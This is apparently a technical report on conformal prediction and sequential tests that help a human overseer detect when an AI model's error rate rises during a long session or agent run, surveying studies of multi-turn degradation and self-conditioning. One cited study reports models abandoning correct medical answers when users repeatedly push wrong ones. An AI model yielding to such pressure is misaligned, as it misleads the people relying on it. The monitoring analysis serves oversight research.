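# Online uncertainty guarantees for AI models whose error rate changes during a session

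## The problem and the basic statistical tools

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how uncertain a prediction is. Most of its methods assume a model that answers separate questions, so that its record on past questions is a fair guide to the next one. But large language models now hold long conversations, or run as agents that plan, call software tools and act on the results for dozens of steps. A model may be reliable at the start of such a session and become unreliable before the end. A human overseeing the work wants to find out in time to take over, without having to step in every few minutes for false alarms.

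This report uses one example throughout. A session, meaning one continuous interaction, has 20 turns, and at each turn the model picks one of eight answers. The model errs 10% of the time through turn 10 and 40% of the time from turn 11 on. A change in the error rate between turns of a session is called drift. The human can escalate, which means taking over a single turn or the rest of the session, but doesn't know that the jump is coming. The human finds out whether an answer was right only when a label arrives. A label is any evidence of whether the answer was right, such as a failed test, a customer's complaint or an expert's check.

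Suppose for now that every label arrives immediately and that errors are independent of each other. The human should expect one error in the first ten turns and four in the last ten. This difference would be easy to spot over hundreds of turns, but it is hard to spot over ten. A human who takes over at the second error will interrupt 26% of sessions before turn 11, while the model's error rate is still at its original level. Waiting for more errors delays the takeover, since even after the error rate jumps, there is a 22% chance that the next three answers are all correct.

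Two families of methods try to improve on simple counting. Conformal methods attach a set of plausible answers to each output. Sequential tests add up evidence during the session and raise an alarm when errors exceed a limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the history of both, which began before language models. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from 1998 onwards. The tests rest on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, and Vovk and colleagues used it in 2003 to check incoming data for change. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the adaptive version of conformal prediction, which moves its threshold after every turn, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

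### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used conformal method. The user keeps some labelled cases, called calibration data, out of the model's training and uses them only to set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the procedure for a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers.

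Split conformal prediction starts from a score, a number that measures how poorly a candidate answer fits the model's output. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer, so an answer with probability 0.70 has a score of 0.30. The user computes the score of the correct answer in each calibration case and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. The user then picks a target miss rate, α, which is the acceptable share of turns on which the prediction set leaves out the correct answer. With n calibration cases, the threshold for including an answer in the set is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

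If that score is 0.85, the prediction set at a new turn holds every answer with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and every other answer at most 0.12, the set holds only the first. If its top three answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.16, the set holds those three. If no answer has a probability above 0.14, the set is empty.

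The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time because of how the scores rank. Suppose we sort the score of the new turn's right answer together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance. This chance is the coverage, and a turn on which the set leaves out the right answer is a miss.

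Even a bad model's sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they have to be larger. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are pure noise. The sets are then random samples of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target. With eight possible answers, such a set would have to contain 7.2 of them on average, which is useless to the user.

The amount of calibration data matters in two ways. With fewer than nine cases, a prediction set can guarantee 90% coverage only by including every possible answer. With eight cases, for example, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. Beyond nine, adding cases makes coverage vary less from one calibration set to another. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, and the user has only one. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues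 calculate how far the coverage of a single threshold strays from that average. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky user may get a threshold that covers only 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### Exchangeability, and how a session breaks it

The argument depends entirely on the new case being "just another case of the same kind." Formally, this condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are not independent, since an ace already dealt can't come up again, but they are exchangeable because shuffling makes every order equally likely.

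In the running example, an error is four times as likely at turn 15 as at turn 5. If the calibration data come from stretches in which the model worked well, 90% coverage holds through turn 10 and fails from turn 11. Coverage then falls less if the sets are larger. A model that is right 90% of the time can meet the target with sets that contain only its top answer, and in that case coverage drops to 60% along with accuracy.

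Drift also has causes inside the session, and these break exchangeability even when nobody can identify a single jump. Each turn depends on earlier ones. If a model misreads a file at turn 4, the misreading stays in its context at every later turn, so the dependence runs forward in time, unlike the dependence among shuffled cards. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the main limitation of conformal coverage for agents. Human interventions are another cause. If the human corrects turn 12, the model continues from a state it would not have reached alone, and turns 13 to 20 no longer resemble calibration sessions in which nobody stepped in, a mismatch that will grow as oversight becomes more effective.

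Gibbs and Candès give a picture of the damage from outside AI. They predicted the volatility of stock prices with a conformal method that never adjusted its target, and measured coverage over two-year windows. It wandered far from 90%, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it failed during the 2008 financial crisis, roughly when someone would have wanted it most. (They show four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the failure was clear there.)

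### Three kinds of coverage

"90% coverage" can mean several things, and a good deal of what people hope for from conformal methods comes from mixing them up.

If calibration data and new cases are exchangeable, split conformal prediction gives marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over many draws of both. Coverage can still differ widely between kinds of case. For example, if half the turns are easy, a method that covers 98% of easy turns and 82% of hard ones meets a 90% target.

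Long-run coverage is an average over the turns of one sequence. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès achieves it with no assumption about the data, which makes the method the natural candidate for sessions that drift. But long-run coverage does not guarantee anything about a single turn. In a session of 20 turns, 90% coverage means two misses, and both may fall on turns 11 and 12. A method can also meet the target with useless sets, by listing all eight possible answers for nine turns, giving an empty set on the tenth, and repeating.

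At turn 11, the human wants a 90% chance that *this* set, at this point in this session, contains the right answer. Such coverage given the present situation is called conditional coverage. Without assumptions, a method can guarantee it only by giving uninformative sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for situations that vary continuously, so that no exact situation ever comes up twice. Any method that guarantees 90% in every situation, whatever process generates the data, must include every candidate answer with a probability of at least 90%, however implausible the answer. With eight answers, that again means at least 7.2 per set on average. A device that ignores the model and lists all eight answers nine times out of ten and none the tenth time does equally well.

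The proof starts with any situation and any answer to it, however silly. It compares the real world with an almost identical one in which that exact situation comes up very rarely and, when it does, the silly answer is always right. Calibration data from the two worlds will nearly always look the same, so the method must behave the same in both. In the second world it has to include the silly answer at least 90% of the time, so it must do so in the real one too.

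When the situations fall into a few groups that the user can recognise in advance, the user can get coverage within each group by setting a separate threshold from that group's own calibration cases. An overseer could do this for coding turns and research turns, for example. This doesn't solve the problem of turn 11, because to group together the turns after the model has become unreliable, the overseer would already need to know when that happened, which is what it is trying to find out.

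### Calibrated probabilities

Stated confidences are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Coverage, by contrast, is a property of sets. If a language model attaches calibrated confidences to its answers, the sets might seem unnecessary.

Calibration alone is of limited help in detecting a change in the error rate because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. In the running example, the model is right on 90% of the first ten turns and 60% of the last ten, or 75% overall. A stated confidence of 75% at every turn is therefore perfectly calibrated over the session, but it does not reveal the drop in accuracy at turn 11.

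Calibration at each turn also doesn't ensure calibration over the whole session. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps, where a single coin flip determines whether each step succeeds. A stated confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole run. But the true probability that both steps succeed is 50% if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. The per-step confidences are the same in both cases because they don't include how the errors depend on each other.

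### Two forms of escalation signal

The simplest signal for escalating a question to a human is a prediction set with more than one answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this rule. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds and give probabilities for every option. The system averages these probabilities and applies split conformal prediction to form the set. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a human gets the shortlist, and if it is empty, a human does a full review.

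Wang and colleagues were mainly worried about debates that end in agreement on a wrong answer. This happened in 586 debates in the final round on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options. With a target miss rate of 5%, the rule flagged 81.9% of them. That is useful, but it leaves about 106 debates in which the shortlist held only one answer and that answer was wrong. They also found that plain cut-offs on the models' probabilities flagged a comparable share, though the conformal version adds the shortlist and the coverage guarantee.

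Wang and colleagues are careful not to overstate this guarantee, which does not apply to single-answer sets taken alone. If 10 of 100 turns are misses and 60 have single-answer sets, all 10 misses may fall among those 60. The answers that the system acts on without a human would then be right only 83% of the time. The guarantee holds for any round fixed in advance, but not for a system that watches every round and acts as soon as the set shrinks to one answer, because such a system favours moments when the set is too small.

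A human who watches a session turn by turn is in the same position, and a sequential test can limit their false alarms. The test keeps a running measure of evidence, called a test martingale, that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while errors stay within the limit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the human looks and whenever the session stops. Such guarantees are called anytime-valid. By comparison, taking over at the second error has a false alarm rate of 26%.

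Each turn's set size can be computed without labels during the session, so the system can send turn 11 to the human before anyone knows whether the answer was right. But this works only if the model's probabilities spread out as the model gets worse. If the model becomes wrong and stays confident, the sets still contain one answer each. A test that counts errors can raise the alarm in that case, but only if labels arrive and only after the model has made several mistakes.

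## How error rates change within a session

The running example assumes that the model gets worse at turn 11. Real models do become less reliable during a session, often much earlier than turn 11, and the size of the change varies a lot between models and tasks. Some of the best-known measurements compare whole sessions instead of turns, so they can't show whether or when the error rate changed within a session.

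### Splitting one question over many turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school maths problems. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour and how many melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the user gave the whole instruction at once.

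Performance fell mainly because the models received the pieces of the task over several turns. They tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on the wrong guess. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the task explains little of the drop.

Performance fell mostly because the models became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times on each model. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between it and the 10th-percentile score more than doubled, to about 50 points. An overseer therefore can't tell from the task alone whether a particular session will go well.

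This compares one-turn sessions with many-turn sessions, so it doesn't yet measure drift within a session, such as from turn 5 to turn 15. A smaller experiment comes closer by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same instructions split into two to eight pieces. The loss already appeared with two pieces, and adding more made little difference, which looks more like a single drop at the second turn than a steady decline.

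Newer models lose a little less accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

A model's score on complete instructions does not reliably predict how much worse it will get over several turns. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models got worse over several turns, but those that scored best on complete instructions did not always decline least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same result for systems that look up documents before answering. Some models barely change. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants still use the right evidence from their history as the state of the conversation varies. GPT-5 used the right evidence in all three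 states in 76 of 100 cases, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and the open models got clearly worse. Estimating drift therefore requires measuring it for the specific model and task.

### Success over a session and errors per turn

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on three sets of medical questions. At the first turn, the model chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. At each later turn, the user suggests another wrong answer and asks whether the model wants to keep its answer or switch. The model passes only if it never switches. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models' average score was 57.4% when they saw all the options at once and 41.0% over the conversation. GPT-5.2's score fell by less than one percentage point, while Qwen 3 32B's fell from 70.2% to 5.9%.

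In another version, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so that the model had to keep choosing "none of the above". This was harder even for GPT-5.2. On difficult cases from a medical journal, it defended a right answer to the end 76.2% of the time but a correct "none of the above" only 49.0% of the time. (Guo and colleagues also report drops from a single-turn baseline, but the baseline figures in their abstention table are identical to those in their accuracy table, so the final levels are a safer guide.)

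Success falls as a conversation gets longer even if the chance of a switch stays the same at every turn, because one switch fails the whole conversation. At a 10% chance per turn, 73% of conversations get through three turns without a switch, and 35% get through ten. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower success to this kind of compounding. Finding drift, meaning a change in the chance of a switch from turn to turn, requires scoring each turn separately.

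*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups, with a judge scoring the answers from 0 to 100. Every model got worse after the first question. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on the second question, and Claude Haiku's had dropped 25 points by the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 51.3 to 44.7 and then stayed between 42 and 48. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which could explain part of the decline.

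Performance can also drop late in a session. In *FronTalk* (2026), where models build web pages over several rounds of feedback, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns but got sharply worse as the text they had to process grew, often beyond 100,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined less.

### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) investigates the causes of drift with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn then declined,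 which is drift in the strict sense.

A model's accuracy might fall during a session because the longer conversation confuses it or because it imitates its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length accounts for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors.

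This second effect is called self-conditioning. A likely reason for it is that language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and after a history full of errors, another error is a plausible continuation. Larger models also showed the effect. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they got worse when the history contained errors.

Earlier errors have little effect on the accuracy of thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, and asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed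 results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones.

Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for models that think before every answer, but the evidence comes from one model family on one arithmetic task, and real agents may behave differently. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They did not test this by rewriting the agents' histories, so some of the agents may have failed repeatedly just because the task was hard.

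*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) split a similar task into its components. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received 400 short records one at a time. It had to process the current record, notice whether the record's code had appeared before, and keep count of the records. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it made no counting errors, and its error rate on the current record stayed near 0.4% per step. But the chance of a first error in recognising repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

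Part of this rise came from repeats 150 or 300 steps after the original, which were harder and could only occur late. The model didn't get worse at recognizing repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, which occurred throughout. It missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Recognition errors also became more common in runs with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation, although this evidence comes from only a handful of errors.

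Serval falsified the count once, by adding 10 to the number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. When every later message stated the true count, the model recovered within two steps.

Whether the error rate appears to drift depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model makes one counting mistake and then counts on correctly from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' rule, it has made one error. If the label instead compares each number with the true count, every turn from the mistake onward is wrong, so the error rate jumps to 100%.

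### Drift that levels off

Drift doesn't have to keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far three smaller models moved away from GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn, they calculated the KL divergence between each model's next-word probabilities and GPT-4.1's, which is zero if the probabilities match and grows as they differ. In one experiment, the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations, and the divergence fluctuated within a fairly narrow band. Reminding the models of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 6% to 12% on average and raised a judge model's ratings from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

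Dongre and colleagues think of this as an equilibrium with a force that pulls the model back. Their evidence is that the divergence tends to fall after it has been high, so a line fitted to predict the next change from the current level has a negative slope. Random noise around a fixed level would produce the same pattern without any such force, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one, and the slope would be about −1. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B are −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The data support a stable level, at least over the eight turns of that experiment. The support for reminders is more mixed, since the estimated level for this model was slightly higher with reminders, at 15.7 compared with 14.8.

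Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also not an error rate, since a model can be right when it differs from GPT-4.1 and wrong when it agrees. Laban and colleagues measured how reminders affect task performance and found a partial recovery. Repeating all earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

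If a reminder works, the error rate comes back down during the session. Errors from before the reminder are then less useful for predicting errors after it, and a monitor that keeps adding them up may raise an alarm about a problem that has already passed.

### Stated confidence over the turns

A monitor without labels has to rely on signals such as the model's confidence, which can change for reasons unrelated to its error rate. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning. Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change, and GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Claude's drop came mostly from open-ended questions,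 where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, all three models' confidence stayed close to 100%.

These results rest on only 15 questions per model. The changes Harshavardhan reports in how well confidence matched accuracy are hard to trust. As a control, the models answered the same question five times in separate, fresh conversations. Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second conversations, although nothing carries over between them, so the measure itself must be unstable.

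Even so, the differences between models can affect the size of prediction sets. If the user sets the threshold on first-turn confidences, Claude's sets could grow by the fifth turn without its answers getting worse, while the other two models' sets should stay about the same size. The experiment did not include a drop in accuracy like the one at turn 11, so it can't show whether confidence would have fallen too.

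### Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

Researchers disagree even about whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a long task. The hazard is the chance that the agent fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. In the running example, if a single error fails the whole task, the hazard is 10% through turn 10 and 40% afterwards.

The research organisation METR measured how often agents complete 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard, or chance of failure, per minute of human time explains the results. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. The theory also predicts that the task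 length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Later analyses pointed to a falling hazard. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Fergus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves in January 2026 and found that the hazard declined for the leading models. Ord then gave up his hypothesis, writing in February that "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on." If that were true of each task, an overseer could monitor an agent less closely once it had got through the first half.

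Zhao argues that these curves can't show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks made up of equal stages. Half are easy, with a 10% risk of failure at each stage, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. At the first stage, 50 easy and 250 hard tasks fail, or 30% of the total. At the second stage, 45 of the remaining 450 easy tasks and 125 of the remaining 250 hard tasks fail, or 24%. At the third stage, 19% fail. The average risk keeps falling because the hard tasks drop out faster, although no task has become any safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

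Running the same task more than once can distinguish between the explanations. The table compares three cases that produce the same success rates on one-stage and two-stage tasks.

| How each task's risk changes | Success on one-stage tasks | Success on two-stage tasks | Two runs of a one-stage task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: all tasks have a 30% risk, then 24% | 70% | 53% | 49% |
| Stays constant: easy tasks 10%, hard tasks 50% | 70% | 53% | 53% |
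| Rises: easy tasks 0%, then 5%; hard tasks 60%, then 72.5% | 70% | 53% | 58% |

With a constant hazard, a model is as likely to succeed at a task in both of two runs as it is to succeed once at a task twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Two successes are less likely than that if the hazard falls during a task and more likely if it rises. Zhao turned this into a statistical test and applied it to the repeated runs in METR's data. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the second, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models, but the results did so for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

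The test needs several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs must be independent of each other, and long tasks must vary in difficulty in the same way as short ones. To draw conclusions about risk *during* a task, Zhao also has to assume that a long task is like a short task that goes on for longer. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks, the data look the same as they would if the risk rose within each task. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could tell these two explanations apart.

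Nobody has yet shown that agents become safer as a task goes on, so the overseer has no reason to reduce oversight halfway through. The hazard also describes only the first failure. Self-conditioning starts after an error, so even if the hazard is constant, the error rate could still drift in sessions that continue after the first failure.

### The shapes of drift and what they demand of a monitor

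A model's error rate can jump as early as the second turn, as it does in *ThReadMed-QA*. A monitor that compares late turns with early ones will miss this jump, because it has only one good turn to compare with. It needs a limit on the error rate that the user fixes in advance. Calibration data from single questions are also inadequate, since they reflect the model's error rate only at turn 1.

In agent runs, a fault may also stay invisible for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A monitor that waits for visible symptoms would therefore raise the alarm when the run was almost over. In 72% of the runs, however, the log contained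 evidence against the error before the failure, so checking intermediate steps could have caught it sooner. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how common such faults are.

When the error rate rises gradually, a monitor has few errors to detect at first. If the rate starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points per turn, it reaches 20% at turn 6, but the expected number of errors over the first five turns is only 0.7. The fault also has no single starting point, so the detection delay depends on the highest error rate the user will accept.

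Self-reinforcing drift can look gradual when averaged over sessions even if it is abrupt in each one. Suppose the error rate is 10% until the model makes its first error and 40% from then on. The average across many sessions rises smoothly from 10% at turn 1 to 20% at turn 5 and 28% at turn 10. In any one session, the rate jumps from 10% to 40% at an unpredictable turn, and in 35% of sessions it hasn't jumped by turn 11. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that drift is gradual. In this example, the first error matters much more than its share of the total suggests. If the human takes five turns to find it, the model will have made two more errors on average, compared with half an error at a constant 10% rate.

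## Setting the threshold before the session starts

When labels arrive late or never, the overseer can set the threshold for the prediction sets before the session and keep it fixed, because updating it after every turn would require labels for the earlier turns. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) gives an example in which labels never arrive. Tracking software estimates the hidden state of a moving system, and nobody observes that state afterwards.

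A user who fixes the threshold in advance can deal with drift in two ways. They can accept that the calibration data differ from the session and work out how much this can reduce coverage, or they can calibrate on whole past sessions, so that the data already contain the drift.

### How much coverage drift can cost

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on the loss of coverage that holds for any data. The method gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that the user expects to resemble the new one. The threshold is the lowest score such that calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The paper mostly presents the method for predicted numbers,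 but *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the same rule for any score, so the method also works for a choice among eight answers.

The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ),

where wᵢ is case i's share of the total weight. The term dᵢ measures how much the data would change if case i and the new case swapped places, and it is a total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the running example, an error has a probability of 10% at turn 5 and 40% at turn 15, so the distance between those two turns is at least 0.3.

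We can see why the bound holds by picking one case at random, possibly the new one, with probability equal to its share of the weight. The chance that its score lies above the threshold is at most 10%, because scores above the threshold hold at most 10% of the weight. If swapping the picked case with the new one made no difference, the new case would also have at most a 10% chance of a miss. With drift, the swap can change the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance for that swap. Averaging these distances over the random pick gives the sum in the bound.

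If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights don't reduce coverage. The distances depend only on the scores, so if the user changes the subject at turn 11 but the right answers' scores keep the same distribution, coverage doesn't drop.

For independent turns, Barber and colleagues show that if the distributions of two turns are a distance d apart, swapping the turns changes the distribution of the data by at most 2d − d². Suppose the user calibrates on turns where the model errs 10% of the time, and the later turns, where it errs 40% of the time, are exactly 0.3 away. Coverage then falls by at most 51 percentage points from the 90% target, so it is at least 39% from turn 11 on. The bound is pessimistic here, since coverage would be 60% with sets that contain only the top answer. Changing the weights can't improve the bound much because every calibration turn is equally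 far from the new turns.

### Giving old turns less weight

Weights are more useful when drift is gradual, because recent cases then resemble the new one more than old cases do. A natural choice is to shrink the weight by a constant factor for each turn further back.

Suppose the turns are independent and the distance grows by at most 0.01 per turn, so a turn ten places back is at most 0.1 away. The user has a long log of labelled turns that ends just before the session. With a factor of 0.9, the latest turn in the log gets a weight of 0.9, the one before it 0.81, and so on. These weights and the new turn's weight of 1 add up to 10. Multiplying each weight by how many turns back it lies and adding the results gives 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.729 + … = 90. The loss is therefore at most 2 × 0.01 × 90 / 10 = 0.18, where the 2 comes from the swap, so coverage is at least 72%.

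But with these weights, the prediction set has to include every answer. A threshold exists only if the calibration cases have at least 90% of the total weight, so their weights must add up to at least 9. With a factor ρ of 0.9, the weights of an infinitely long log would add up to ρ/(1 − ρ) = 9, so any finite log falls short. In general, even with a very long history, the factor must be at least 1 − α. Otherwise no finite threshold exists, and the set for a numerical prediction is infinitely wide.

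A factor of 0.95 avoids this once the log contains 13 turns. It also gives more weight to old data, and for a long log the possible loss rises to 0.38, which leaves a guarantee of only 52%.

For steady drift, the user can do better by giving the nine latest turns a weight of 1 and ignoring the rest. This puts the total weight of 9 as close to the new turn as possible. The loss is at most 0.09, so coverage is at least 81%. However, the threshold is then the highest of the last nine scores, so it will vary a lot from turn to turn.

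Even this guarantee applies only to the first turn of the session. If no labels arrive during the session, then by turn 20 the latest labelled turn is 20 turns earlier. The bound then allows coverage to fall by 43 percentage points, so it guarantees only 47% coverage.

Barber and colleagues tested a factor of 0.99 on much longer sequences. In simulations with 2,000 data points and a 90% target, gradual drift lowered the coverage of the unweighted method to 83.8%, while the weighted version reached 88.8% with intervals about 15% wider. On 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. But the weights draw on roughly the last hundred labelled cases, five times the length of the session in the running example.

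Sudden changes need even more labelled data. If the data changed completely k turns ago, the loss with a factor ρ is at most ρ^k. At turn 20 of the running example, nine turns after the jump, the loss can be as high as 0.63 with ρ = 0.95, even if all nine labels have arrived. Bringing this bound below 0.1 takes 45 turns from the jump.

At least in this simple form, the bound also requires the user to choose the weights before seeing the data, so an overseer can't discount old turns just because the current session seems to be going badly. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution that doesn't resemble the old data at all.

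### Calibrating on whole sessions

The user can avoid comparing early turns with late ones by treating each past session as a single calibration case. The method in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) assumes that predicted trajectories, such as the path of a drone, are exchangeable with each other, but the steps within a trajectory need not be. In the running example, turns 5 and 15 are not exchangeable, but the sessions are exchangeable if the error rate also jumped at turn 11 in the past sessions.

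The method reduces each past session to one number, the highest score the right answer received in any of the 20 turns. A higher score means the answer fits the model's output worse. With 99 past sessions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these numbers. In the new session, the set at each turn contains every answer that scores at or below this threshold.

By the same ranking argument as for single turns, the new session's worst score has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The right answer's scores at the other turns are no higher than the worst one, so there is a 90% chance that all 20 sets contain the right answer. The overseer can still form each set as soon as its turn arrives, because the threshold stays the same throughout the session.

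This is much stronger than 90% coverage at each turn. If misses are independent, a method with 90% coverage per turn covers all 20 turns in only 12% of sessions (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The figure is higher if misses cluster in a few bad sessions. Another way to cover the whole session is to divide α among the turns, giving each a target miss rate of 0.1 / 20 = 0.005. The chance of a miss anywhere is then at most the sum, 0.1. But a finite threshold at a miss rate of 0.005 requires at least 199 calibration sessions.

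| Method | Coverage guaranteed by the method | Calibration sessions needed for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% target at each turn | 90% at each turn | 9 |
| α divided among 20 turns | 90% for all 20 turns together | 199 |
| Worst score of each session | 90% for all 20 turns together | 9 |

Nine calibration sessions are the minimum, but relying on so few is risky. The threshold is then the highest of the nine sessions' worst scores, and its coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. About 13% of users would get a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of sessions.

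The main drawback is that the sets get larger. If misses are independent, covering all 20 turns in 90% of sessions requires sets that contain the right answer on about 99.5% of turns. Their size depends on how good the model's second and third guesses are. In the worst case, when the model's first choice is wrong, the other seven answers are equally likely to be right. Even sets of seven answers would then cover all 20 turns in only 48% of sessions, so the method would have to list all eight answers on most turns.

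A single threshold also has to work for both easy and hard turns. In the running example, most of the worst scores come from the last ten turns, so the sets are larger than necessary during the first ten, and the human would be asked about turns that the model handles well.

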